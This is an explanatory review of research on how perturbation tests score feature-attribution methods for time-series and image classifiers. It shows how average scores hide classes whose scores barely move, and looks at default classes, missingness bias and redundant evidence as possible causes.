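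Baer and colleagues tested two networks on each dataset. ResNet is a convolutional network with connections that skip some of its layers, and InceptionTime applies filters of several lengths in parallel. The researchers tested plain gradients, Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad, Gradient SHAP and feature occlusion on both networks.

Each class had 300 test instances, so each two-class dataset contributed 600 series and ElectricDevices contributed 2,100. Baer and colleagues stopped at 50% of each series, reasoning that the remaining features usually carry little information about the class. They tested the nine constants separately from the six named strategies (zero, local mean, the two kinds of noise, sign flip and inversion).

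The six named strategies alone produced 240 average scores. Feature occlusion usually scored highest. Integrated Gradients and Gradient SHAP had similar scores, noticeably lower than feature occlusion's, and plain gradients often scored near or below zero. The zero and local-mean strategies usually gave the highest averages. The main exceptions involved InceptionTime, where Gaussian noise gave the highest average for three methods on FordB and two on Wafer.

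Someone who saw only these averages would probably choose feature occlusion and test it with zeros or local means.

### One class that hardly moves

Baer and colleagues examined one combination they considered typical, the FordB dataset with the InceptionTime model and replacement by the local mean. The average scores of the five methods lie between −0.07 and 0.10, and each method has many individual scores close to zero. The pattern is much clearer when the scores are split by class.

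For Integrated Gradients, Gradient SHAP and feature occlusion, series in class 1 have higher scores, with a long tail of very high ones and few negative ones, while series in class 0 cluster tightly around zero. Plain gradients and SmoothGrad show what Baer and colleagues call an inverse pattern, in which most class 1 scores are negative. Class 0 scores are again centred near zero, so class 1 is the class whose scores shift away from zero under all five methods.

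The size of the difference can be calculated from the two published scores. When the classes are the same size, the adjusted score is the lower class mean, and the higher one is twice the average minus the adjusted score. Together with the described pattern, this gives the class means below. The last two columns may be off by about 0.01 because the published averages are rounded.

| Attribution method | Average DS | Adjusted DS | Class 0 mean | Class 1 mean |
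|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature occlusion | 0.10 | 0.014 | 0.01 | 0.19 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.09 | 0.013 | 0.01 | 0.17 |
| Gradient SHAP | 0.08 | 0.014 | 0.01 | 0.15 |
| SmoothGrad | −0.07 | −0.134 | −0.01 | −0.13 |
| Plain gradients | −0.07 | −0.158 | 0.02 | −0.16 |

The averages rank the five methods almost entirely by how well they do on class 1. The methods differ by about 0.03 at most on class 0, so this test gives little reason to prefer feature occlusion to plain gradients for that class. Even the class 1 mean of 0.19 combines many low scores with a smaller number of high ones.

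With feature occlusion, class 0's scores stayed close to zero under all six named perturbation strategies. Class 1 responded most strongly to Gaussian noise, which raised the overall average to 0.18. The adjusted score was 0.026, so the class means were about 0.03 for class 0 and 0.33 for class 1. The increase in the average came almost entirely from a larger effect on class 1, which already responded to perturbation.

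### Average and adjusted scores side by side

The same thing happened on FordA. With InceptionTime, Integrated Gradients and the local mean, the average was 0.167 but the adjusted score was 0.000, so one class had a mean of zero and the other a mean of about 0.33. Feature occlusion had a higher average, 0.20, but its adjusted score was also 0.000.

The table shows how much the result varied across datasets, methods and strategies.

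| Dataset and network | Attribution method | Replacement | Average DS | Adjusted DS | Class means |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FordA, InceptionTime | Integrated Gradients | Local mean | 0.167 | 0.000 | 0.00 and 0.33 |
| FordA, InceptionTime | Plain gradients | Local mean | −0.092 | −0.188 | −0.19 and 0.00 |
| Wafer, ResNet | Feature occlusion | Local mean | 0.33 | 0.038 | 0.04 and 0.62 |
| Wafer, InceptionTime | Integrated Gradients | Local mean | 0.05 | 0.048 | 0.05 and 0.05 |
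| Wafer, ResNet | Feature occlusion | Gaussian noise | −0.16 | −0.367 | −0.37 and 0.05 |
| Wafer, InceptionTime | Feature occlusion | Gaussian noise | −0.20 | −0.419 | −0.42 and 0.02 |
| ElectricDevices, ResNet | Feature occlusion | Local mean | 0.27 | 0.219 | Seven classes |
| ElectricDevices, ResNet | Integrated Gradients | Local mean | 0.24 | 0.130 | Seven classes |

On the three two-class datasets, 26 of the 180 combinations had an average of 0.10 or more, and the penalty removed over two-thirds of the average in each of these. The lower class mean was below 0.05 in all 180 combinations. Integrated Gradients on Wafer with InceptionTime and the local mean came closest to 0.05, with both classes scoring about that much. The adjusted score rewards even results like this one, although both class scores are low.

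On FordA, the adjusted scores are no longer useful for choosing a method. The highest of the 60 is 0.005, and several others are 0.002 or 0.003.

#### Negative scores on Wafer

The lowest adjusted scores in the comparison of named strategies were on Wafer under Gaussian noise. Feature occlusion scored −0.42 in one class, meaning that replacing the features it ranked lowest hurt the prediction far more than replacing those it ranked highest. Integrated Gradients also had a class mean of about −0.2 with both networks. In these cases the other class scored near zero, so the average was only about half as negative as the worse class's score.

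On Wafer, feature occlusion on ResNet scored 0.33 on average when the replacement was the local mean, and the lower of its two class means was slightly positive. The rankings are the same whichever replacement the test uses, so the result under noise is not enough to conclude that the method ranks one class's features backwards. Reversing the rankings to fix that result would lower the average under the local mean from 0.33 to −0.33.

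The noise also changes which method looks best. With InceptionTime, Gradient SHAP averaged 0.18 under Gaussian noise and feature occlusion averaged −0.20. With zeros instead of Gaussian noise, feature occlusion averaged 0.28 and Gradient SHAP 0.05. Neither lead is strong evidence that the method does well on both classes, because the adjusted scores for the two higher averages are only 0.033 and 0.016.

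#### Smaller losses on ElectricDevices

Baer and colleagues describe Wafer and ElectricDevices as more resilient to the adjustment than the Ford datasets. The difference is slight for Wafer, whose best adjusted score is 0.048, but clear for ElectricDevices. On ElectricDevices with the local mean, all ten combinations of network and method kept at least half of their average score, and feature occlusion kept about four-fifths.

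Part of this resilience comes from having seven classes. Suppose k of C classes have a mean of zero and the rest all have the same positive mean. The penalty is then

Δ = k / (C − 1) × average DS

When one class scores zero, the penalty cancels the whole average if there are two classes, but only a sixth of it if there are seven. Feature occlusion on ResNet averaged 0.27 with the local mean. If one class had scored zero and the other six 0.315, the adjusted score would have been 0.225, close to the actual 0.219. The result is therefore compatible with a complete failure on one class of household device, but moderate differences among all seven could also produce it.

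The same formula limits how many classes can have failed. Two classes at zero would have lowered the adjusted score for feature occlusion to 0.18 or less, so at most one class can have scored zero. For Integrated Gradients, with an average of 0.24 and an adjusted score of 0.130, two could have. The ElectricDevices results are therefore good evidence that a perturbation test can work for most classes at once, but not that it worked for all of them.

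### Constant replacement values

The grid of constants tests whether a different fixed value would have changed the flat class's score. Because the series are standardised, a constant of 0.5 is half a standard deviation above the mean.

On the Ford data, a constant of 0.5 often gave the best adjusted score. With feature occlusion on FordB and InceptionTime, changing the constant from zero to 0.5 raised the adjusted score from 0.015 to 0.039. On FordA with ResNet, the score rose from 0.005 to 0.010. These were the highest adjusted scores for any constant on the two datasets, so changing the constant raised the lower class mean but left it close to zero.

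Negative constants mostly gave negative adjusted scores. The table shows this for feature occlusion with InceptionTime.

| Constant | FordA | FordB | Wafer | ElectricDevices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1.5 | −0.106 | −0.074 | −0.423 | −0.074 |
| 0 | −0.001 | 0.015 | 0.016 | 0.162 |
| 0.5 | 0.002 | 0.039 | 0.047 | 0.144 |
| 1.5 | 0.001 | 0.013 | 0.040 | 0.063 |

On the two-class datasets, a score well below zero means that at least one class had a negative mean. The attributions are the same in every row, so the replacement value alone turned a score near zero into a clearly negative one. On FordA, changing the replacement value from 1.5 to −1.5 lowered the adjusted score by 0.107. Both values are equally far from the mean of the data, so how extreme they are can't explain the difference. Baer and colleagues suggest that the direction matters because of how the value aligns with what the network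 has learned about each class.

There are exceptions. On ElectricDevices with InceptionTime, plain gradients, SmoothGrad and Gradient SHAP had positive adjusted scores for every negative constant. The best constant on Wafer varied by method and network. It was 1.5 for plain gradients with ResNet, −0.5 for plain gradients with InceptionTime, and 1 for feature occlusion with InceptionTime. For feature occlusion on ElectricDevices with ResNet, a constant of 0.5 had an adjusted score of 0.269, compared with 0.226 for a constant of zero and 0.219 for the local mean. With InceptionTime, the local mean scored 0.229, higher than any constant.

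These results are evidence against treating zero as a neutral default. Using 0.5 as the replacement value for every dataset also looks unwise, because it suits the engine recordings but is not reliably the best value for the others.

### Whether stronger strategies have larger gaps

Baer and colleagues conclude that the most effective perturbation strategies often show the largest differences between classes. As a test of this conclusion, the table shows their published scores averaged over all five attribution methods and both networks. The penalty is the average DS minus the adjusted DS. On a two-class dataset, it equals half the gap between the class means.

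| Replacement | FordA average | FordA penalty | Wafer average | Wafer penalty | ElectricDevices average | ElectricDevices penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local mean | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.07 |
| Zero | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| Sign flip | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| Inversion | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Uniform noise | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
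| Gaussian noise | 0.04 | 0.05 | −0.02 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.03 |

FordA fits the claim well, and FordB mostly does. On FordB, the local mean, zero and Gaussian noise have the three highest averages and the three largest penalties, although Gaussian noise has the highest average and only the third-largest penalty. On Wafer, Gaussian noise is a clear exception, with the lowest average and the largest penalty. Its strongly negative scores in one class both lower the average and widen the gap between classes.

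Where the claim holds on two-class data, much of it follows from arithmetic. If one class has a mean of 0 and the other a mean of M, the average is M/2 and the penalty is |M|/2. When M is positive, raising it increases the average and the penalty by the same amount. So if one class has a mean of 0 under every strategy, the strategy with the highest positive average must also have the largest gap among those with positive averages. This link is not separate evidence that a strong strategy treats classes less fairly than a weak one.

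For the same reason, a small gap between classes does not make a perturbation strategy better. Uniform noise had a small penalty on FordA because it had little effect on either class. With Integrated Gradients and InceptionTime, its average was 0.020 and its adjusted score was 0.000, so one class scored about 0.04 and the other 0. Choosing uniform noise over the local mean would shrink the gap by losing the information about the class that can be tested.

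A strategy could have scored 0.33 on both FordA classes. It would then have had no gap and a higher average than any of the six strategies achieved, so arithmetic alone does not explain the flat class. None of the six came close to scoring 0.33 on both classes, which is more informative than the correlation between average and gap.

ElectricDevices gives a fairer test because no single flat class can cancel the average. The six strategies rank in the same order by average and by penalty on this dataset, as we would expect if the claim is right. But the penalty grows much more slowly than the average. The penalty is about a third of the average for the local mean, two-fifths for zero, and larger than the average for Gaussian noise. The strongest strategy therefore had the largest differences between classes in absolute terms, but the smallest relative to its score.

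The combinations tested on the Ford data are also not fully independent evidence. Zero and the local mean have almost identical average scores there, such as 0.173 and 0.167 for Integrated Gradients on FordA with InceptionTime. This is probably because engine noise swings quickly around zero, so its mean over a window of 50 time points is also close to zero. If so, the two strategies with the best averages and largest gaps on the Ford data are nearly the same. FordA and FordB are also very similar datasets.

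Baer and colleagues acknowledge that four datasets and two architectures may not be enough to generalise from, and that the patterns may partly reflect how they trained their networks. They attribute the success of the best strategies mainly to class-specific behaviour of the models "rather than genuine attribution quality", which goes further than the scores support. The scores show which class the high averages come from, but a class could also be flat because its attributions are poor. Baer and colleagues later examined this possibility with artificial data in which they knew the relevant features.

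## Why the score of one class may hardly move

Class 0 of FordB scored close to zero with all five attribution methods. The attributions may have been poor for that class, or the model's prediction may have barely changed no matter which time points the test replaced.

### A default class

A model that separates two classes only has to recognise one of them. It can learn what class 1 looks like and put everything else in class 0, its default class. Ordinary training doesn't prevent this. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) explains that such training teaches a model which label to predict but not which evidence to use.

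The model uses no evidence for class 0, so removing features from a class 0 input can't take any away. Unless the replacement values happen to look like class 1, the prediction stays at class 0 in both the MoRF and the LeRF run. DS is then close to zero, regardless of which features the attribution method ranked first.

The clearest example is a classifier of graphs, which are sets of nodes joined by edges, such as atoms joined by bonds. *DT+GNN* (Müller, Martinkus and colleagues, 2022) builds a graph classifier out of small decision trees so that people can read its rules. One of its tasks was to tell graphs containing a "house" (a square with a triangle on top) from graphs containing a "cycle" (a ring of nodes). It learned to answer "house" if at least five nodes belong to a house, and "cycle" otherwise. The rule doesn't describe a cycle, yet the classifier's test accuracy was 1.00.

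The importance scores reflected this rule. In an example with a house, every node of the house scored highly, but in an example with a ring, only one node of the ring did. Müller and colleagues call the second explanation incorrect. They also note that nothing in the input should count as important when a bias term (a constant that a network adds regardless of the input) decides the prediction, a point they credit to Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer's *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* (2021). *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) concludes that no explanation method will find the default class's pattern, because the model doesn't use it.

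The second example is less clear-cut. MUTAG is a dataset of molecules in two classes, mutagens (which cause genetic mutations) and non-mutagens. In *GNNInterpreter*, Wang and Shen (2022) suspected that their 94.7% accurate classifier predicted "non-mutagen" by default. They generated 1,000 small random graphs, attached five groups of three nodes to each, and varied how many of the five were nitro groups (NO₂), which are more common in mutagens.

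| Nitro groups | Average probability of "non-mutagen" | Average probability of "mutagen" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 0.76 | 0.24 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.07 | 0.93 |

A single nitro group makes almost no difference, and the average favours "mutagen" only when there are four or more groups. This makes sense if every molecule in MUTAG contains a nitro group, as Müller and colleagues report, because then only the number of groups could help separate the classes.

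The last column, read from bottom to top, resembles a MoRF curve for a mutagen. Replacing nitro groups with random groups lowers the predicted probability of the mutagen class from 0.93 to 0.02. A non-mutagen has no such curve, because its probability of the non-mutagen class starts at 0.98 and it has no nitro groups to replace.

Wang and Shen also tested a classifier that separates graphs with cycles from acyclic ones. It made no mistakes on its test set, but it gave random graphs an average probability of 0.86 of being acyclic. Random graphs of that type and size almost always contain cycles, so "acyclic" looks like another default. However, the random graphs in both experiments may differ a good deal from the training data, so the results are weaker evidence than a readable rule would be.

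A prediction can depend partly on what is absent from the input. *Explanations based on the Missing* (Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues, 2018) presents a method that identifies what has to be absent as well as what has to be present. For the MUTAG classifier, a good explanation of "non-mutagen" might be that the molecule has too few nitro groups. A perturbation test can't check that explanation because it only alters features that are already there.

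### The available drop

A default class limits how high DS can go. Let p be the probability of the explained class on the original input, and r its probability on the fully replaced input. The difference p − r is the available drop. If every point on both perturbation curves lies between r and p, the LeRF curve can never be more than p − r above the MoRF curve. The mean difference can't be larger than that either, so

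DS ≤ p − r

By the same argument, DS can't fall below −(p − r), so a completely reversed ranking would also score close to zero when the available drop is small. If r is higher than p, the same argument holds with p and r swapped.

Suppose a two-class model assigns an all-zero series to class 0 with probability 0.97. A class 0 instance whose class probability starts at 0.99 can then score at most 0.99 − 0.97 = 0.02. A class 1 instance that also starts at 0.99 can score up to 0.96, because the model gives the all-zero series a 0.03 probability of being class 1. If the classes are the same size, no attribution method could average more than 0.49 or get a class-adjusted score above 0.02.

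With a fixed replacement value, the fully replaced input is the same for every instance, so the two limits depend on each other. The table assumes all instances start at 0.99.

| Probability of class 0 on the replaced input | Limit for class 0 | Limit for class 1 | Limit for the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.96 | 0.49 |
| 0.75 | 0.24 | 0.74 | 0.49 |
| 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.49 |

Changing the replacement value can raise the limit for one class only by lowering it for the other. The limit for the average stays at 0.49, so the average can be as high when the test works for only one class as when it works for both.

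A large available drop makes a high score possible but doesn't guarantee one. If a test replaces the whole input, both curves end at r, so their last difference is always zero and DS stays slightly below the limit. If both curves fall at the first step, DS is near zero even with an available drop of 0.96.

#### When the limit fails

The limit holds only if the curves stay between r and p, though they don't have to fall steadily. A curve can leave this range when the input is partly replaced if the instance contains evidence both for and against its class.

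In an invented example, a small classifier adds its bias term and the contributions of its features to get the log-odds of a class, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of that class. The bias term alone gives class 0 log-odds of 3.48, or a probability of 0.97. In one class 0 instance, feature A adds 4.00 and feature B subtracts 2.88, so the total is 4.60, or a probability of 0.99. Replacing a feature with zero removes its contribution.

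| Step | MoRF curve | LeRF curve | LeRF minus MoRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.65 (A replaced) | 0.999 (B replaced) | 0.35 |
| 2 | 0.97 (both replaced) | 0.97 (both replaced) | 0.00 |

DS is about 0.18, nine times the supposed limit of 0.02. The MoRF curve drops well below 0.97 and then recovers when the test removes the evidence against class 0. A default class can therefore have a clearly positive score if its instances contain some evidence for the other class. Researchers can check for this in their own data because the test already records every point on both curves.

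#### The link to Integrated Gradients

Adding up a model's rates of change between two inputs gives the total change in its output. The attributions of Integrated Gradients therefore sum to the difference between the outputs for the actual input x and the reference input x′:

sum of attributions = F(x) − F(x′)

If F is the probability of the explained class and the reference is the fully replaced input, this sum equals the available drop. In the all-zero example, the attributions add up to 0.02 for a class 0 instance and 0.96 for a class 1 instance.

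Attributions can be large even when their sum is small. On the log-odds scale, features A and B have attributions of 4.00 and −2.88, which add up to 1.12. Integrated Gradients would rank the two correctly, even though most of their influence cancels out.

How large the difference between classes looks also depends on the scale. A drop from 0.99 to 0.97 is a change of 1.12 in log-odds, while a drop from 0.99 to 0.03 is a change of 8.07. The second drop is 48 times as large as the first in probability but only about seven times as large in log-odds. The score of a default class therefore stays flat partly because it is measured in probability, which barely changes near 1 even when the underlying evidence changes noticeably.

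### Replacement values that act as evidence

A model may predict a default class when an input contains no useful information. Replacement values also carry information, since a model may associate a flat line or a black square with a class. Baer and colleagues point out that replacing important features with such values could strengthen a prediction instead of weakening it, even if the attributions are correct.

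The additive classifier shows why the direction of a replacement matters. Suppose its feature weights for class 0 add up to −4. Replacing every feature with zero leaves only the bias term, which gives class 0 log-odds of 3.48 and a probability of 0.97. Replacing every feature with 1 lowers the log-odds to −0.52 and the probability to 0.37, while replacing every feature with −1 raises the probability to 0.999. The values 1 and −1 therefore shift the prediction toward opposite classes, although they are equally far from zero. A similar effect could explain why positive and negative constants give different results on the Ford data.

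#### Missingness bias

Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) named this problem in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*. They blacked out patches of 16 by 16 pixels in ImageNet photographs and recorded how a ResNet-50 network classified the result. Its predictions for the original photographs were spread fairly evenly over the classes. As they blacked out more patches, the predictions shifted toward a few unrelated classes such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton.

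When Jain and colleagues blacked out patches of a flatworm photograph, the network labelled it a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which patches were black. A grid of black squares looks somewhat like a crossword. The network's predictions also changed quickly when the researchers blacked out the least relevant patches first. With a quarter of the image black, most of its new predictions had little to do with the original ones.

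Many of these errors seem to come from the ResNet's unfamiliarity with black patches rather than from lost information. A vision transformer, which processes an image as a set of patches, mostly kept its predictions when the researchers left the patches out instead of colouring them black. The two networks have different designs, so this isn't a perfect comparison, but the ResNet also did much better after training on partly blacked-out images.

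Jain and colleagues then examined what this does to a test of explanations. They used LIME, an attribution method that hides random parts of an image and fits a simple model to the resulting predictions. Their test removed the top-ranked patches and checked whether the predicted class changed. For the ResNet, they compared four rankings:

- LIME explanations of the network itself
- LIME explanations of a second ResNet with different random starting values
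- LIME explanations of the vision transformer
- a random ranking

All four changed the ResNet's predictions at about the same rate, so the test couldn't distinguish the ResNet's own explanations from random ones. When patches were left out of the vision transformer's input, its own explanations did best and random ones changed few predictions. The ResNet's explanations may also have been poor, because LIME itself relies on blacking out patches. When Jain and colleagues repeated LIME with eight different fill colours, the explanations of the ResNet agreed with each other barely more than random ones would.

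Missingness bias can produce a low DS in two opposite ways. A photograph of a maze may keep its label however many patches turn black, so both curves stay high. A photograph of a flatworm may lose its label after a few patches turn black, whichever patches they are, so both curves fall almost immediately. Jain and colleagues measured the shift in predictions but not DS by class, so these effects on class scores are an inference from their results.

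#### Measuring the shift

Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, measure missingness bias with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. Let p_c be the share of original inputs that the model assigns to class c, and q_c the share after random removal of features. The bias is then

D = Σ q_c × ln(q_c / p_c), summed over all classes

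If a model splits the original inputs 50/50 between two classes and the altered inputs 90/10, the result is

D = 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161 ≈ 0.37 nats

A nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms. The value would be 0 if the shares didn't change and 0.69 if every altered input ended up in one class. The order matters, because swapping the original and altered shares would give 0.51.

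Jain and colleagues used entropy instead, which is highest when a model predicts all classes equally often. If the shares start at 50/50, entropy falls from 0.69 to 0.33, and this drop of 0.37 equals the divergence. The two measures can differ on unbalanced data. If the shares went from 90/10 to 10/90, the entropy wouldn't change, but the divergence would be 1.76 nats.

Neither measure replaces the available drop. Both count predicted labels, so in a two-class model a fall in probability from 0.99 to 0.55 doesn't change either one. They also don't detect errors that cancel out: if half of class 0 moved to class 1 and half of class 1 moved to class 0, the shares would still be 50/50 and the measured bias would be zero.

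#### A tumour that remains visible

Sridhar and colleagues tested a vision transformer trained to find tumours in brain scans. It correctly labelled one scan "tumor", but when they blacked out irrelevant parts of the scan, the prediction changed to "healthy", although the tumour was still visible. Predictions shifted toward "healthy" across their scans, even when they avoided masking the central patches, where a tumour was most likely to be.

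A simple default class can't explain this result, because a model that answers "healthy" unless it finds a tumour should still answer "tumor" when the tumour is visible. The black patches must either have counted as evidence for "healthy" or have interfered with recognising the tumour. This model was also a vision transformer, so using one doesn't prevent the problem if a researcher blacks out patches instead of leaving them out.

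In a perturbation test, healthy scans would probably stay "healthy" whether the most relevant patches are removed first (MoRF) or the least relevant (LeRF). For tumour scans, the model's output could drop a lot, but the LeRF curve could fall along with the MoRF curve because removing irrelevant patches is enough to change the prediction. Both classes could then score poorly.

### Redundant and spread-out evidence

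A class can also score close to zero even when its available drop is large and the replacement values are harmless. This happens if the input contains more evidence than the model needs, so the model still makes the same prediction after some of it is removed.

*Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (Himmelhuber, 2021) found this in another graph task with houses. The whole house led to the correct prediction in nearly all cases, but so did the square or the triangle alone. If the top of the triangle were removed, the remaining square would therefore usually be enough for the correct prediction. Müller and colleagues found something similar when their classifier had to identify nodes that belong to a ring. It decided based on a node's immediate surroundings, before information from the whole ring could have reached that node.

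How much redundancy lowers DS depends on where the test stops. Suppose a pattern occurs ten times in a recording, the ten copies cover 60% of it, and any one copy is enough for a probability of 0.99. A perfect ranking puts all ten copies first, and the test removes them one after another. If the test stops at 50% of the recording, as the tests by Baer and colleagues did, at least one copy is still intact. Both curves are then flat and DS is zero, even though replacing the whole recording would lower the probability to 0.03.

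If the same test continued to the end, the MoRF curve would fall at about 60% and the LeRF curve only near 100%. DS would be about 0.4 × 0.96 = 0.38. Stopping halfway makes sense only if the remaining features matter little, which would not be true for a class like this one.

Evidence can also be spread so evenly that no feature matters more than another. *Explaining Image Classifiers* (2024) gives the example of a brain scan labelled "no tumor". A tumour could appear anywhere in the brain, so all pixels are equally important to the negative result. A perfect attribution would give them all the same score, so the order of removal would be arbitrary and the expected DS would be zero, however large the available drop was.

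### Which cause fits the time-series results

The causes leave different traces in the prediction for the fully replaced input and in the two curves.

| Cause | Available drop for the affected class | MoRF and LeRF curves |
|---|---|---|
| The class is the model's default | Small | Both usually stay high |
| The replacement value favours the class | Small or negative | Both usually stay high |
| The replacement value favours another class | Large | Both may fall early |
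| The evidence is redundant | Large | Both stay high until little evidence is left |

Each mechanism has direct evidence from at least one study. Müller and colleagues could identify a default class from their model's rule, Jain and colleagues observed the shift toward mazes and crosswords, and Himmelhuber showed that part of a house is usually enough. None of these studies linked its mechanism to a difference in DS between classes.

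For the time-series data, the cause has only been inferred. Baer and colleagues hypothesize that the classifier is biased, meaning that it associates certain replacement values with certain classes. Positive and negative constants had different effects, which supports this hypothesis. A default class could also explain the flat scores on FordB, but so could redundant evidence, because engine noise runs through the whole recording and the test replaced only half of it. Checking what the model predicts for a fully replaced series would help distinguish these explanations.

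A classifier can be perfectly accurate and still have a default class, as the house classifier shows. In their follow-up study with artificial data, Baer and colleagues argue that classifier bias can't be responsible for the class differences they found, because nearly all of their networks were at least 90% accurate. Such high accuracy rules out a strong preference for one class on unaltered inputs, but not a default class.

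One of their artificial datasets suggests that the classifier may affect the per-class scores. Each series contains noise and a rising trend that lasts 60 of the 150 time points, and the trend rises twice as high in class 1 as in class 0. A network could learn to recognise the steep trend and treat class 0 as the default. Replacing values with zero should then hardly change the score for class 0. The table shows the mean DS by true class.

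| Network | Attribution method | Class 0 | Class 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionTime | Integrated Gradients | −0.01 | 0.72 |
| InceptionTime | Feature occlusion | 0.03 | 0.63 |
| ResNet | Integrated Gradients | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| ResNet | Feature occlusion | 0.34 | 0.09 |

InceptionTime fits this expectation, but with ResNet the score of class 1 hardly moves instead. The data, the attribution methods and the replacement value are the same for both networks, so which class hardly moves must depend at least partly on the network. Either the networks respond differently to zeros, or the attribution methods explain a different class well for each network.

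## Whether the explanations or the test differ between classes

A gap between class scores may mean that the attributions are worse for one class or that the test is less sensitive for that class. DS can't distinguish between these explanations because it depends on both the quality of the ranking and the model's response to the replacement values.

To separate the two causes, researchers need a second measure that doesn't alter the input. With artificial data, they can plant a feature at a known place as the only intended difference between two classes, then check whether the highest attribution scores fall there. Baer and colleagues did this in their follow-up study of June 2025 and compared the results with DS for each class.

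### Eight datasets with a planted feature

Each series in the study has 150 time points and consists of background noise plus one feature. The feature is a level shift (a stretch that is higher than the rest), a pulse, a sine wave or a rising trend. Both classes of a dataset contain the same kind of feature. In four datasets its amplitude is 1 in class 0 and 2 in class 1. In the other four it lasts 30 time points in class 0 and 60 in class 1.

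Baer and colleagues trained a ResNet and an InceptionTime network on each dataset. They explained the predictions with plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and feature occlusion, and ran the perturbation test once with zeros and once with Gaussian noise.

The location of each attribution was scored by the area under its precision-recall curve, computed by going down the time points from the highest attribution score to the lowest. At each position, precision is the share of the points so far that lie in the planted window, and recall is the share of the window found so far. If the top ten points include eight from a 60-point window, precision is 0.80 and recall is 8/60, or 0.13. The area is 1 if all the window's points come first.

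A random ranking has an area roughly equal to the prevalence, which is the share of the series that the window covers. That would give the class with the longer feature an unearned advantage, so the study corrects for it:

location score = (A − π) / (1 − π)

Here A is the raw area and π is the prevalence. A raw area of 0.6 becomes 0.33 for a 60-point window, where π is 0.4, and 0.5 for a 30-point window, where π is 0.2. In both cases, a random ranking scores about 0 and a perfect one scores 1. A negative score means that the window's points tend to come late in the ranking.

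### Opposite results from the two measures

The table shows the location scores, averaged over the two networks and three attribution methods.

| Difference between classes | Feature | Class 0 | Class 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amplitude | Level shift | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| Amplitude | Pulse | 0.31 | 0.46 |
| Amplitude | Sine wave | 0.22 | 0.53 |
| Amplitude | Trend | 0.21 | 0.32 |
| Length | Level shift | 0.09 | 0.01 |
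| Length | Pulse | 0.22 | 0.47 |
| Length | Sine wave | 0.29 | 0.42 |
| Length | Trend | 0.11 | 0.16 |

Class 1 has the higher location score in seven of the eight datasets, but class 0 has the higher DS in six. So the two measures differ on which class is better explained in at least five datasets.

Baer and colleagues also computed rank correlations between the location score and DS. The average correlation for each dataset and class ranged from −0.18 to 0.291. Both extremes came from sine waves, the lowest in class 0 of the amplitude dataset and the highest in class 1 of the length dataset.

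These correlations are weak, but they address a narrower question than the class comparison. The study computed one correlation per series and then averaged them. Each correlation uses at most twelve pairs of scores, from two networks, three methods and two replacement strategies. If the networks rely on different parts of the series, combining their scores can also weaken a correlation that exists within each network.

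### What the average over networks hides

The counts of seven and six come from scores averaged over both networks, which hides that the low-scoring class can differ between networks. This is clearest for the trends that differ in amplitude, where DS with zeros was low for class 1 with ResNet but for class 0 with InceptionTime. For Integrated Gradients, the table also gives the location scores and the DS with Gaussian noise.

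| Network | Class | Location score | DS with zeros | DS with Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 0 | 0.074 | 0.446 | 0.391 |
| ResNet | 1 | 0.278 | 0.051 | −0.020 |
| InceptionTime | 0 | 0.451 | −0.011 | 0.181 |
| InceptionTime | 1 | 0.588 | 0.718 | 0.331 |

The reversal also appears with Gaussian noise, for both Integrated Gradients and feature occlusion. Averaged over these two methods and both replacements, the class scores are 0.36 and 0.04 for ResNet and 0.10 and 0.49 for InceptionTime. Averaging the two networks gives nearly equal scores of 0.23 and 0.27, although each network has a large gap between the classes.

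The InceptionTime rows are some of the best evidence that the test can create a gap between classes. Integrated Gradients located the trend nearly as well in class 0 as in class 1, with scores of 0.451 and 0.588, but DS with zeros was about 0 for class 0 and 0.718 for class 1. The 0.14 difference in location scores seems too small for worse attributions alone to explain the much larger difference in DS.

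ResNet's results for class 0 are harder to explain. Its location score of 0.074 is close to random, but its DS of 0.446 means that the order of removal mattered a lot. The attributions seem to have identified time points that this network depends on, few of which can be in the planted window. If so, the low location score may reflect the network more than the attribution method.

#### Changing only the replacement value

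The trends that differ in length allow a cleaner comparison, in which only the replacement value changes and the network and attributions stay the same. The scores below are for InceptionTime.

| Attribution method | Replacement | DS for class 0 | DS for class 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | Zero | 0.066 | 0.404 |
| Integrated Gradients | Gaussian noise | 0.259 | 0.135 |
| Feature occlusion | Zero | 0.145 | 0.245 |
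| Feature occlusion | Gaussian noise | 0.210 | 0.101 |

Both methods do better on class 1 when the test uses zeros and on class 0 when it uses noise. The rankings of the time points are the same in both cases, so their quality can't explain why the order of the classes reverses. At least part of the gap between the classes must come from the test.

The length datasets have a further problem, because the test replaced a different number of time points in each class. The stopping point affects DS because DS is a mean over steps. Suppose the LeRF curve stays at 0.95 while the MoRF curve falls in a straight line from 0.95 to 0.05 over the first 30 time points and stays there. The mean difference is about 0.45 if the test stops after 30 points and 0.68 if it stops after 60. Two classes with identical curves could therefore differ in DS by more than 0.2.

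#### One weak classifier

Only one of the 16 networks was less than 90% accurate. This was InceptionTime on pulses that differ in amplitude, with an accuracy of 72.3% and an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 0.70.

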